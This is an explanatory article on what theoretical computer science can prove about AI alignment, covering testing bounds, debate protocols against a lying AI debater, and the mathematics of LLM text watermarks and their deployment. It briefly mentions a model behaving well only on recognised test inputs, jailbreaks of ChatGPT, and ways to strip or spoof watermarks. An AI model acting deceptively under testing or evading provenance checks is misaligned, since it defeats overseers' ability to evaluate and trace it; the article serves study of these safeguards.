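# What provable guarantees theoretical computer science can offer for AI alignment

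## What a provable guarantee says and what it needs

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers mostly do this by trial and error. They train a model on human ratings of its answers, have testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and examine the model's inner workings where they can. Theoretical computer science, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do with limited time, memory and information, offers another kind of evidence, called a provable guarantee. This is a theorem that a stated system has a stated property under stated assumptions.

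The wish for theorems comes from a fear that ideas which work only empirically will fail when it matters most, against a system far more capable than any they were tested on. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on alignment at OpenAI, expresses this fear in *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk that describes recent progress in the field as almost entirely empirical. He admits that he has no systematic answer, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or plausibly could. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he argued that a science needs a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because scientists need something external to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had the theory decades before it had interesting experiments, deep learning had data but almost no theory, and alignment had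 neither for a long time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The parallel is encouraging but loose because, unlike with AI safety, everyone already agreed on what it means for a bridge to stand up.

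The systems in question are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, passes a list of numbers x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry. The first layer computes σ(W₁x + b₁), and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. The transformers behind today's language models contain MLPs along with other kinds of layer, and have billions of weights.

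### The parts of a guarantee

Most theorems that bear on alignment have the same form: if a problem H is hard, then for every model in a class C, the property φ holds with probability at least 1 − δ on inputs drawn from a distribution D or chosen by an adversary.

The property φ is the specification, and it must be stated mathematically, so "the network labels at least 99% of these images correctly" can serve as one but "the network is helpful" cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the goal that an AI system never act in a way that causes harm to a human. Turning this goal into a specification requires formal definitions of harm and causation, for which there are proposals but no easy answers. It also requires a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to effects outside the computer.

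The theorem covers only members of the class C, so a result for MLPs with random weights does not automatically transfer to a trained transformer. A guarantee for a distribution D covers typical draws from D, while a guarantee against an adversary covers any input the adversary can find with the computation it is allowed. The probability may be over the inputs, a secret key, the training run or the checker's coin flips, so readers need to check which is meant. For example, "for 99% of keys the scheme never fails" is a very different guarantee from "for every key the scheme fails on 1% of inputs".

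The hardness assumption relies on a few terms from complexity theory. As a working definition, theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gives everyday examples of the same gap between checking and producing: it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one.

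Aaronson's example of an NP problem is whether any input makes a given network output 1. With n binary inputs there are 2ⁿ candidates, but anyone can check a proposed one by running the network on it. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If an output of 1 stands for something dangerous, the safety claim "no input makes this network output 1" belongs to coNP, because one bad input refutes it. It is far less clear what could confirm the claim, short of trying every input. This is the formal version of the complaint that testers can find faults but cannot show that there are none.

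NP-hardness is a worst-case statement. It means that if P does not equal NP, as is commonly believed, no efficient algorithm handles every network, but the networks people train may still be easy. An average-case statement concerns most instances drawn from a specified distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, since a code is useless if only a few keys are secure. So cryptographers assume, for example, that no efficient algorithm factors the product of two large random primes. Nobody has proved any assumption of this sort, and a proof would show that P does not equal NP.

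Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions from such assumptions. A pseudorandom function takes a short secret key k and an input x and returns F_k(x). To test it, an observer without the key queries either F_k or a truly random function and tries to tell which it is. The function is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time observer does noticeably better than guessing at random. A language model that draws its random choices from such a function can leave a watermark in its text, a signal that the holder of the key can detect and other people cannot.

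### The baseline that a theorem must beat

Any theorem about a model's failures has a cheap competitor. Draw N inputs independently from some distribution, run the model on all of them, check every output, and suppose that none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

If the failure rate were above 3/N, a system would pass N tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore state 3/N as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is three in a million. This is a provable guarantee, and it doesn't require a theory of neural networks, access to the weights or a hardness assumption.

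A bound of three failures in a million is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests, each with a reliable check of the output. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention, from which they infer a failure rate "probably" below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so "probably" here means about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles.

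A larger weakness is that test results hold only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. The car's record applies only to the same operating domain, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. With language models, some users deliberately search for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Worse, a model might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only on those inputs. Passing the tests would then provide no information about its behavior in deployment, however many more tests were drawn from the same distribution.

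Knowledge of a system's structure can support a stronger guarantee than testing alone. Suppose two detectors each pass a million tests, which gives 95% confidence for each that its failure rate is below three in a million. If their failures are independent, we can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate at which both fail together is below 9 × 10⁻¹². Testing the pair directly would take hundreds of billions of runs to reach that figure. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which the tests did not establish and which may well be false if the detectors learned from the same data.

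### Debate, and the claim that nobody can state

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about a different use of theory, based on interactive proofs. Complexity theorists have long studied these proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The two exchange messages, and the verifier flips coins. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with small probability. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that a polynomial-time verifier can check in this way exactly the claims that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. That class contains NP and coNP and, theorists believe, much more. Interactive proofs therefore seem well suited to alignment, with a human as the verifier and a superhuman AI as the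 prover.

The proof's main technique also shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the prover claims that a logical formula in n variables is true for exactly K of the 2ⁿ settings of its variables. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on 0s and 1s but is also defined at other numbers. The prover is now claiming that the polynomial's values at the 2ⁿ settings add up to K. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which it claims is the sum over every variable but the first. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to K, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to justify the value at r. If the prover lied about K, it must send a wrong polynomial to pass the check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the prover almost certainly has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum in the next round.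 After n rounds there is no sum left, and the verifier detects the false claim by computing the original polynomial at a single point.

That last step is possible only because the verifier has the formula. Aaronson points out that theorems like IP = PSPACE need a mathematical statement of the claim, and that nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want." He suggests that finding one may be "like, 90% of the problem."

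Theorists have partly got round this by modeling human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no, and studying computations that may consult it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the proof of IP = PSPACE no longer works when an oracle is added. It fails at the last step above, because a person's judgment has no value at a random point between "yes" and "no". AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, still works with an oracle. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each may attack a single step of the other's argument, the opponent must then defend that step, and they continue until the dispute has narrowed to a question that a human can judge directly.

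The 2018 theorem allowed the debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computation, but for a narrower class of problems. In general, a dishonest debater can produce an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot efficiently find, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. The newest protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by restricting the shape of arguments.

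In their example, Alice, an AI agent, claims that the published literature supports a certain modelling assumption, where "supports" means that a majority of the papers are correct and favour it. She asserts that two thirds do. If she is lying about the majority, at most half do, so she has lied about at least 1/6 of all the papers. Her opponent Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds and finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Had she claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show this.

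Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by the "fractional block sensitivity" ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. With d levels of sub-claims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run. For example, if ρ is 4 and there are three levels with 99 sub-claims at every step, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but Bob's chance per run is at least 1/64. About 300 runs, each ending with one human judgment, raise his overall chance of catching the lie above 99%.

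This guarantee is unusually strong. It holds for each individual claim, whereas the best earlier protocol for the same class of problems was sound only on average over a distribution of questions. It holds whatever strategy Alice uses, doesn't require inspecting the debaters' internals, and depends on no unproved hardness assumption. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use fewer than about ρ^d queries. The guarantee requires that true claims have decompositions of low sensitivity and that the honest debater can find them. It also takes the oracle's answers as the specification, so if the judge is systematically wrong about the small questions, the protocol will give the wrong answer to the large one. The protocol thus leaves the problem of specifying what we want to human judgment, which may be the right place for it, but no theorem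 shows that human judgment solves it.

Chen and colleagues object to debate on other grounds. Debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this. They study what a single prover can do instead. Other researchers had shown that no general method exists when an oracle is involved, so Chen and colleagues add conditions. One condition is that the computation be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check, using about 1/ε queries in the most efficient version. That version is secure only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Others are secure against provers with unlimited computation but require more work from the verifier.

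In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026) proves lower bounds on the communication that alignment requires. He considers N agents, both human and AI, and M tasks, each with an objective f_j that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expectations of every f_j lie within ε of one another. For some objectives and beliefs, any protocol needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The bound rises to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) for a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can shift likelihoods only by a bounded factor, where ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. An explicit algorithm reaches agreement after about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)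 messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, so agreement is possible but can take many messages. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should settle on a few objectives. This follows if the number of values is enormous, since the lower bound grows only linearly with M, and if real disagreements resemble the worst cases he constructs. The same obstacle remains, because the agents are given objectives they can evaluate, and nobody has to ask whether those objectives capture what people want. The criterion is also only that the agents agree with each other, which they may do while all of them are wrong.

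### The size of the proof

Even if somebody wrote down the specification, proving that a system meets it would be very hard. Leike, in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), considers a theorem of the form "this system is fully aligned" and explains the difficulties. A theorem about a model the size of GPT-3 has to include its 175 billion parameters, so the statement alone takes at least 175 gigabytes. The model has around 10^10,000 possible inputs, most of them random noise, and a proof must cover even the unusual ones that testing may ignore. The specification would itself be learned and faulty, and might be another neural network. In 2022, the best verification tools could show little more than that small image classifiers resist imperceptible changes to a picture.

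The length of the proof is a bigger difficulty than the 175 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary disk. The claim that no input makes a network misbehave is a coNP-type claim, and if NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some networks that never misbehave have no short proof that they don't. This is again the worst case. A trained network may behave well for a reason, and a reason can be much shorter than a list of inputs. Leike himself suggests that verification may end up looking like interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. In that case, researchers would come to understand every neuron and use what they learned to write a far more compact proof. Whether such reasons exist in general is an open question, and the no-coincidence conjecture is one attempt to make it precise.

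Guarantees can also be weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues count an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification as a guarantee, or even an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Neither requires a separate argument for every input. PAC learning, the classical theory of when a learned rule will do well on new examples, has given statistical guarantees since the 1980s without analyzing individual weights, but only for new examples from the same source as the old ones.

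The theorem also doesn't have to be about the whole model. A watermark's guarantee concerns the step at which a language model picks its next word, and it is the same for a model with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion. The debate theorems treat the debaters as black boxes. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on "self-proving" models, which accompany an answer with an interactive proof that that answer is correct, so the user doesn't need a theorem about the model's other answers. All of these guarantees avoid the size problem by not covering most of the model's behaviour.

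A more ambitious proposal is to build the guarantee during training instead of verifying the finished network. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model of their environment as they interact with it, while also building a symbolic abstraction small enough for formal analysis. The proof would be about the abstraction, so its size would no longer depend on the number of weights, but it would be useful only to the extent that the abstraction matches the world. The paper cites work in which researchers could measure that mismatch, and results on safe improvement for agents that learn by trial and error, as signs that the combination is feasible, but it presents the combination as a vision.

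## A text watermark that leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "today the weather is", it might give "warm" 0.5, "cool" 0.3 and "wet" 0.2. A much simpler program, the sampler, then draws one token at random with those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time. Chatbots normally run at a higher temperature, so a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers.

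Aaronson devised this watermark at OpenAI in autumn 2022. It changes only the sampler, replacing the random numbers used to choose each token with the output of a pseudorandom function. The provider can later use the function's key to recognise the text.

In his conversation with Filan, Aaronson discussed two ways to recognise a model's text that are more obvious than watermarking. A provider could log every response and look up suspect passages, but a user might exploit the lookups to learn what other customers had asked for. The provider could also train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. Early classifiers attributed parts of Shakespeare and the Bible to a machine, and Aaronson expected the problem to get worse, because language models are built to predict what a person would write. That forecast has not clearly come true. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post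 from August 2026, Aaronson says that he now sends colleagues who suspect cheating to Pangram, a commercial classifier. But there is no theorem about how often a classifier will wrongly attribute a person's writing to a machine.

### The rule for choosing a token

The provider first picks a secret key. At each step the sampler takes the last few tokens of the text, adds a candidate token i, and feeds this short string to the pseudorandom function, which returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. It does this for every candidate. The network supplies the probabilities p_i as usual, and the sampler emits the token with the largest value of

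r_i^(1/p_i).

Aaronson's prototype used strings of five tokens, so r_i depended on the candidate and the four tokens before it.

Suppose that in the weather example the function returns 0.60 for "warm", 0.55 for "cool" and 0.90 for "wet". The three values are 0.60² = 0.36, 0.55^3.33 ≈ 0.14 and 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the sampler picks "wet". An improbable token has a large exponent, so the sampler picks it only if its r is close to 1. If the function had returned 0.80 for "wet", its value would have been 0.33 and the sampler would have picked "warm".

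The claim to prove is that token i wins with probability exactly p_i, provided the r's are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Write Z_i for r_i^(1/p_i). For any z between 0 and 1, Z_i is below z exactly when r_i is below z^(p_i), which happens with probability z^(p_i). Differentiating gives the probability density of Z_i at z, which is p_i z^(p_i − 1). For token i to win with the value z, every other Z_j must be below z. The probability of that is the product of all the other z^(p_j), which equals z^(1 − p_i) because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. Multiplying the two gives

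p_i z^(p_i − 1) × z^(1 − p_i) = p_i.

The powers of z cancel, and integrating the constant p_i from z = 0 to z = 1 gives p_i, as claimed.

The scheme takes its name from an equivalent form of the rule. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) also has the largest value of ln p_i − ln(−ln r_i), where the term −ln(−ln r_i) follows a Gumbel distribution. Statisticians already sampled this way, but Aaronson generated the Gumbel noise from a key so that someone with the key could reconstruct it later.

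### The detector

Given a text of T tokens, the detector recomputes r for each token that appears in it, using the key and the preceding tokens, and adds up the scores:

S = ln(1/(1 − r₁)) + ln(1/(1 − r₂)) + … + ln(1/(1 − r_T)).

Detecting the watermark requires neither the model nor the prompt. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay does not hand in the prompt, and without it nobody can recover the probabilities p_i. Aaronson told a reader of his blog that detection without the prompt was, in some sense, the main technical problem his scheme solved.

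In text written without the key, the r's behave like uniform random numbers, so each term of the sum has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Watermarked text scores higher because the sampler tends to pick tokens with a large r. By the proof above, the winning value Z is uniform between 0 and 1 whichever token wins, so the r of an emitted token is a uniform number raised to the power p_i, which is closer to 1 when p_i is smaller. If k tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the largest r, and the average score per token is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. That is 1.5 for two tokens and about 2.9 for ten.

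For a text of 100 tokens with two equally likely options at every step, the average score is 150 if the text is watermarked and 100 if it is ordinary. Ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 10, since the variances of the 100 independent terms add up to 100, and they reach 150 only about six times in a million. A provider that accepts one false alarm per thousand ordinary texts can set the threshold lower, at about 134. Watermarked scores have a standard deviation of about 11, so the detector misses roughly 7% of them at that threshold. With 200 tokens and the same rate of false alarms, it misses fewer than one in a thousand.

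These false-alarm rates are exact. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that builds on Aaronson's. It states formally that the score of unmarked text follows a Gamma(T, 1) distribution, which gives the provider the threshold for any desired error rate. This holds whatever the author's style or native language, because the randomness is in the key, which the author doesn't know. The probability is therefore over keys. Once a provider has fixed its key, each existing text has one score, so an essay that is wrongly flagged will be flagged every time anyone checks it. The calculation also assumes that the terms are independent. A song lyric that repeats one line fifty times would count the same r's fifty times, so a detector should score each distinct string of tokens only once.

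### How much text a detector needs

The signal's strength depends on the entropy of the model's choices, which measures how uncertain the next token is. For token probabilities p_i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is 0 when one token is certain and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 1/2.

Sander and colleagues give a proof that the average score per token is at least 1 + (π²/6 − 1)H, or about 1 + 0.645H. For two equally likely tokens the bound is 1.45, close to the true 1.5. After T tokens, the watermark has therefore raised the score by at least 0.645HT, while the random spread of ordinary scores has grown only to √T. For the rise to equal z standard deviations, it is enough that

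T = (z / 0.645H)².

So text with half the entropy can need four times the length. The false-alarm rate falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the required length grows only with the logarithm of the confidence. Aaronson described this theorem to Filan, saying that the detector needs a number of tokens proportional to ln(1/α)/H² to be wrong with probability at most α.

The detector needs far more tokens when the text is predictable. If one token has probability 0.99 at every step and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 and the average score is about 1.048. The detector then needs about 10,700 tokens to reach the five-standard-deviation gap that took 100 tokens in the earlier example.

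A better detector can recover some of this loss without any change to the sampler. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces the score ln(1/(1 − r)) with 1/√(1 − r), up to a cap. In nearly predictable text, the evidence comes from the rare unlikely tokens, because the model emits one only when its r is very close to 1. A token of probability 0.01, when chosen, typically has an r of about 0.993. The logarithm gives this a score of 5, against an average of 1 for ordinary text, and the square root gives it 12, against an average of 2. The cap keeps a few chance values of r near 1 from giving ordinary text a high score too. If the unlikely token has probability β, the text length needed for detection grows roughly as 1/β, up to logarithmic factors, whereas Aaronson's bound grows almost as 1/β². Lattimore also proves that no detector without access to the model can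 do much better, with any watermark of this general kind. The proof treats the next-token probabilities as independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is a strong simplification of real prose.

*TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another improvement, which is to mark tokens in pairs. Two successive choices between two equally likely tokens amount to one choice among four equally likely pairs. If the Gumbel rule chooses the pair, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08, so 100 tokens yield 50 scores that add up to about 104. Ordinary text would average 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the gap is more than seven standard deviations, compared with five when tokens are marked one at a time.

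No such improvement helps when one token has probability 1. The rule then emits that token whatever its r is, and the token's score averages 1, just as in ordinary text. Any other scheme that preserves the probabilities must also emit that token under every key, so the token cannot contain information about the key. A correct list of the first 200 primes leaves room for a watermark only in its spacing and formatting. A reader of Aaronson's blog joked that a watermarked model would answer "2+2=5". Aaronson replied that watermarking acts only where there is entropy, and there is almost none after "2+2=".

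Researchers disagree about how much entropy computer code has. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty, because a programmer can choose variable names, spacing and the order of a sum. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses code as its example of text whose next token is nearly determined. Both could be right, because the watermark depends on the model's own uncertainty, not on how many programs would have worked. If a model almost always uses one naming convention, its choice of names provides little entropy, however many conventions exist.

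### What else the guarantee assumes

The key has to stay secret, because anyone who holds it can compute the score and change words until the text passes as human. They can also write an offensive text that scores high, so that it looks like the provider's work. Aaronson told Filan that he would have liked a public key that lets anybody check for the watermark and a private key needed to insert it, but he did not know how to build such a scheme.

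The contexts must also rarely repeat, because the pseudorandom function returns the same r's whenever it gets the same string, and the proof covers only one choice at a time. Suppose a context occurs twice in a response, each time with two equally likely continuations, A and B. An ordinary sampler produces AA, AB, BA and BB with probability 1/4 each. The Gumbel sampler makes the same choice both times, so it produces AA or BB with probability 1/2 each. The response as a whole then has the wrong probability, even though each choice has the right one. In the worst case, the text falls into a loop. To prevent this, the sampler can keep a list of the contexts already used in a response and switch to ordinary random sampling when one repeats. The watermark is then distortion-free, which means that every complete response has its original probability, averaged over the key. Sander and colleagues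 omit this step from most of their tests because contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat.

Longer contexts make repetition rarer but also make the watermark more fragile, since changing one word alters the r of every token whose context includes it. Aaronson advised guessing how often an editor will change a word, say once in every K words, and keeping the strings shorter than K. His five-token strings were such a compromise.

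With a fixed key, a user who submits the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice, even at a high temperature. TextSeal's sampler avoids this by choosing at random between two keys at each token, which makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. With a fixed key, every customer also gets the same r's after a common phrase such as "one of the". The theorem still holds because it averages over keys, but someone who collects enough responses might notice the pattern. Cryptographers have designed stronger schemes that rule this out.

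Finally, detection works only if the provider runs the scheme and the text reaches the detector mostly intact. A person who downloads a model's weights can use an ordinary sampler to produce unmarked text. Paraphrasing or translating marked text will remove most of the signal.

### The green list, which does change the probabilities

Another well-known watermark, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, changes the model's output probabilities and so lacks the property that Aaronson proved. Before each word, the sampler picks a pseudorandom "green" set of tokens and raises their probability. The detector checks whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

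The shift does not average out over keys. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.99, a wrong one has 0.01, each is green half the time, and the sampler multiplies green tokens' weights by seven before rescaling. When only the wrong token is green, its probability rises to 6.6%. When only the correct token is green, the wrong one's probability falls to 0.14%. In the other half of cases it stays at 1%, so the average over all keys is about 2.2%, more than double the original error rate. In return, the green list can put some signal into almost predictable text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a negligible effect on quality. That may well be true of ordinary prose with a mild shift, but it is an experimental finding, and a stronger signal requires a larger shift.

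The distinction has already caused confusion in public debate. When Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, the technology writer John Gruber attacked it for adulterating the text. Another of Aaronson's readers traced the complaint to an explainer that demonstrated the green-list method, whereas Anthropic had said that its watermark would preserve the probabilities. Gruber later conceded that a watermark might leave quality unchanged but thought it highly unlikely. The proof shows that it can. A watermarked answer does differ from the one the user would otherwise have received, but a second unmarked answer to the same prompt would differ too.

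### From OpenAI's prototype to general use

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype of Aaronson's scheme that seemed to work well, but OpenAI's leadership decided not to release it. According to Aaronson, they worried mainly that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a competitor without one. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by BTW Media gave different reasons, saying that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect people who don't speak English.

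Google DeepMind was first to put a similar method into a major product, as SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Its sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a tournament between them, in which a pseudorandom function of the key and context determines the winner of each pair until one token remains. Averaged over keys, both candidates in a pair are equally likely to win, so the final token has the same distribution as a single ordinary draw. The same prompt can still produce different answers because the sampler draws the candidates with real randomness.

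In a live experiment reported in *Nature* in 2024, Google DeepMind served watermarked responses to some Gemini users and unmarked ones to others. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, well within chance. For TextSeal, Sander and colleagues asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of texts in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality. The theorem makes such tests unnecessary for an ideal sampler, but they are a useful check on what it leaves out, such as repeated contexts and software mistakes. Both teams were testing their own product.

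Anthropic's watermark is based on SynthID. It applies worldwide to new models released after 2 August 2026, with older ones to follow, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. OpenAI then reversed its earlier decision and announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced it, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI planned to add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and developers elsewhere can switch it on for selected models.

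TextGrain first picks a group of tokens and then a token within the group, keeping the relative probabilities inside the group, as Exame's *Entenda como funciona a marca d’água invisível nos textos do ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Aaronson's original rule uses all the available entropy for the watermark, since the key and the context fully determine the next token. TextGrain lets the developer decide how much entropy to use for the watermark and how much to keep for variety.

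OpenAI's figures show how far real text is from the coin-flip example. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token answers to everyday psychology questions and 95% of 400-token answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A Gumbel detector would achieve roughly the same if the watermark raised the average score by 0.2 per token, less than half the 0.5 that two equally likely tokens provide. Detection was much worse on mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026), as one would expect from the entropy bound. A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for the use many teachers have in mind, since the detector would flag about three of every 300 essays written without AI. Lowering the rate to one in ten thousand would avoid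 most of these errors, but the detector would then miss more short texts, which are already the hardest to detect.

Few people can run any of these detectors. Google requires an application for its text detector, and Aaronson complained in December 2025 that Google was stingy with access. OpenAI is admitting only approved researchers and expert organisations at first. Anthropic said in August 2026 that anyone would be able to check for its watermark, but it was still working on the tool.

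### The legal duty in the European Union

Aaronson credits the EU with this change. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The duty now applies to both old and new systems. Mondaq's *Show Me The AI* lists an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing and do not substantially alter the user's text, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

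The Act does not prescribe a method, but a voluntary code of practice from the European Commission calls for at least two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organisations, including Google, had signed the code by the end of July. Identifying AI-generated text depends mostly on the watermark, because metadata is attached to a file and is lost when somebody copies the words into an email.

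Article 50(2) requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It sets no minimum text length, detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, the quantities that a theorem about watermarks relates. Desmarais therefore finds it uncertain whether textGrain satisfies the law. A provider that preserves its model's probabilities cannot put a statistical watermark into an answer that the model was certain to give, so the feasibility qualification clearly applies in at least that case.

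## Watermarks that survive editing, and the limit on how far they can

A distortion-free watermark preserves the probability of each single response, but patterns can still show up across many responses that share a key. If the key is one long list of random numbers that the sampler uses to choose the tokens of every response, a repeated prompt gets the same answer each time. The provider could instead keep 1,000 lists and pick one at random for each response. But a user who sent the same prompt 40 times would still have a better than even chance of seeing some answer repeated word for word, and the detector would have to try all 1,000 lists. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that adding lists never solves the problem, because if there are few enough lists for an efficient detector to try, an efficient user can notice the repeats.

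### A definition that covers many responses

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define the stronger property through a test like the one for pseudorandom functions. A distinguisher D, which can be any polynomial-time program, gets access to the original model and to a second system. The second system is either the same model again or the watermarked one. D can send any prompts it likes, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 0 or 1. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

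|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat_k) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here Wat_k is the watermarked model with secret key k, and λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c. The distinguisher may know everything about the scheme except the key.

Under this definition, a watermark cannot noticeably lower a model's quality by any measure that a program can compute. If it noticeably lowered the model's exam scores, a program could tell the watermarked model from the original by giving both exams. The definition must limit the observer's computing power, because an observer with unlimited time could try every possible key. Christ and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, that is, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is equivalent to assuming that pseudorandom functions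 exist.

Christ and colleagues give each response its own random numbers by using the beginning of the response as its label, r. The detector also needs the label, and the sampler can't print a separate one in the text. The sampler starts with ordinary randomness and adds up −log₂ p for each token it emits, where p is the token's probability. A token of probability 1/8 adds three bits, and a token of probability 1 adds none. When this total, called the empirical entropy, reaches λ bits, the sampler fixes the text so far as r and chooses each later token with the number F_k(r, i), where i is the token's position. Responses with different labels therefore use different numbers, and another response to the same prompt will begin with the same r with probability at most 2^(−λ). The detector tries every possible beginning of the text as r and checks whether the rest scores higher than chance allows.

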